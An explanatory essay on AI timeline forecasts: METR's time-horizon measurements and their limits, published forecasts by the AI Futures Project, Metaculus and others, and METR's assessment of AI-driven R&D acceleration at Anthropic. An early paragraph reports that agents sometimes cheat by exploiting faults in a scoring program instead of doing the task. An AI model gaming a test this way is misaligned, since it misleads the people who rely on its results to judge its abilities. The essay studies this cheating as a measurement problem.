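Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of its tasks. One broken task or unusual success can then change the result a lot.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty about an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent may exploit a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, but cheats in 20 of those passes. Counting cheating as success gives a score of 60% and a horizon longer than those tasks. Counting it as failure gives 40% and a shorter horizon. Discarding the 20 runs leaves 40 successes in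 80 attempts, which puts the horizon at exactly that length. None of these rules is obviously right, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

Rising spending explains part of the growth in the horizon when spending is measured in dollars. If an agent's cost stays at 3% of a person's pay, the cost of a task at the limit of its ability doubles whenever the horizon doubles, so a fixed dollar budget per task would have produced slower growth. The LessWrong analysis of METR's data found that spending explains little when measured relative to wages, which is the measure an employer choosing between a person and an agent would care about most.

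Some progress doesn't depend on longer thinking. *Think Fast*, a study that used data up to April 2026, predicted that models answering without a chain of thought would pass a seven-minute time horizon by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solves nearly all the tasks used to measure it. But a forecast based only on inference compute would miss this gain, which came from training.

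### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times on them know little about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

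METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

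Records of real work show a larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeded at research tasks inside each company. At OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent task length was about nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's series gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

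If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the delay is longer for forecasts that look further ahead.

Part of the gap comes from comparing AI with different people. Naam accepts that an expert may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which would reduce the factor of 33 to just over three. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, though researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Naam's data also cover only five months at one company. Even so, they come from the kind of work that matters most for forecasts of the fastest progress, so forecasters shouldn't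 treat METR's horizon as a direct measure of what AI can do in a research laboratory.

### What the published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, has published its assumptions in unusual detail. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that such an AI would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

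A simple calculation shows what each change is worth. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model of early 2026, as four hours. With 2,000 hours in a working year, steady doubling from there would take this long:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 4.8 years | 3.5 years |
| One working year | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

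The faster doubling time saves more than a year, and the lower requirement saves six to nine months. Three years from early 2026 is early 2029, which is still later than Kokotajlo's median, so his forecast depends on growth speeding up.

The horizon requirement is largely a guess. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their method tracks uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help, and estimates how often it doubles. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. Uplift measures real work more directly, but someone still has to decide how much of it would make engineers unnecessary.

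In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The table compares this with other forecasts.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
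|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Depends on the forecast above |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |

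The first and last rows describe very different events, so much of the gap between their dates comes from the definitions. The second row is a fairer comparison because automating all white-collar work is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. Those two forecasts differ mainly on how much AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI researchers to remove the remaining weaknesses quickly, while a date around 2050 makes sense only if some occupations remain hard to automate for decades or AI research slows down.

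The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts differ mainly because they use different definitions. The Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts differ partly because Metaculus includes robotics, which a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't need. The Metaculus forecast also predates the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November.

Ord gave no date for AGI. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project about whether something will replace RL and inference as sources of growth once they become expensive. Naam disagrees with the project about how well benchmarks represent real work. The question for thezvi is how much to infer from one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

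The condition in the first row may already be failing. Twenty days after the AI Futures Project published its forecast, Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. Whether that counts as a substantial slowdown depends on how long it lasts and what other labs do.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of benchmark progress. *Think Fast* predicted for 2029 or 2030 what Astra probably achieved in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that AI had improved at agentic coding faster than they had expected. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration that METR reported in November at only about 4%. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

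The record is less clear for forecasts about real work. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that the speedup in progress from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both findings can be right, because AI may help researchers a great deal with many short tasks without being able to complete a long one alone.

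A forecaster who keeps moving the date closer may have learned from new evidence, but may also have ignored evidence that was already available. According to thezvi, people who changed their minds only after METR's report had ignored such evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months. The revisions show that the published uncertainty was too narrow, because a forecast given to the nearest year is too precise if one report can move its median by three years.

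### Research done by AI

All the growth rates so far could change if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Efficiency would then improve faster each year, and an estimate based on past years would be too low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff, and they used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index grew about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

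Forecast dates vary widely across that range. From a baseline of 15 points a year, a gain of 30 points takes 22 months if the ratio is 1.1, 13 months if it is 1.9 and 8 months if it is 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. With a ratio of 1.9, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it lasted.

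Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists mainly of easily checked tasks, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

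On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, instead fits the same points with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, extending the 29-point trend would predict too much, because the jump wouldn't repeat. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other laboratories. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

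Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with a much smaller overall effect. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes

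1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would only go twice as fast. To gain more, AI has to speed up the other half, which might include choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. AI's weakness at research judgement and a shortage of chips could both keep that half slow.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each new generation makes research *r* times as fast, and each further generation needs *d* times as much research as the last. The development times are then

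12, 12 · (*d*/*r*), 12 · (*d*/*r*)², …

months. If *r* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, they are 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and they keep shrinking. If *r* is 1.25 and *d* is still 1.5, they are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but only in the first does the feedback sustain itself.

METR's ratio of 1.9 measures how fast progress is now. It doesn't show how *r* compares with *d*, which researchers could estimate only from several measurements made in the same way over successive generations. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

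Suppose half of the toy forecast's growth of one order of magnitude a year comes from research and half from more compute. If AI doubles the research half, growth rises to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and a thousandfold increase takes two years instead of three. If the feedback sustains itself, the wait could be much shorter, though chips or power would eventually limit the feedback. A trend from 2026 already includes some of AI's help, so a forecaster who uses it also has to avoid counting that help twice.
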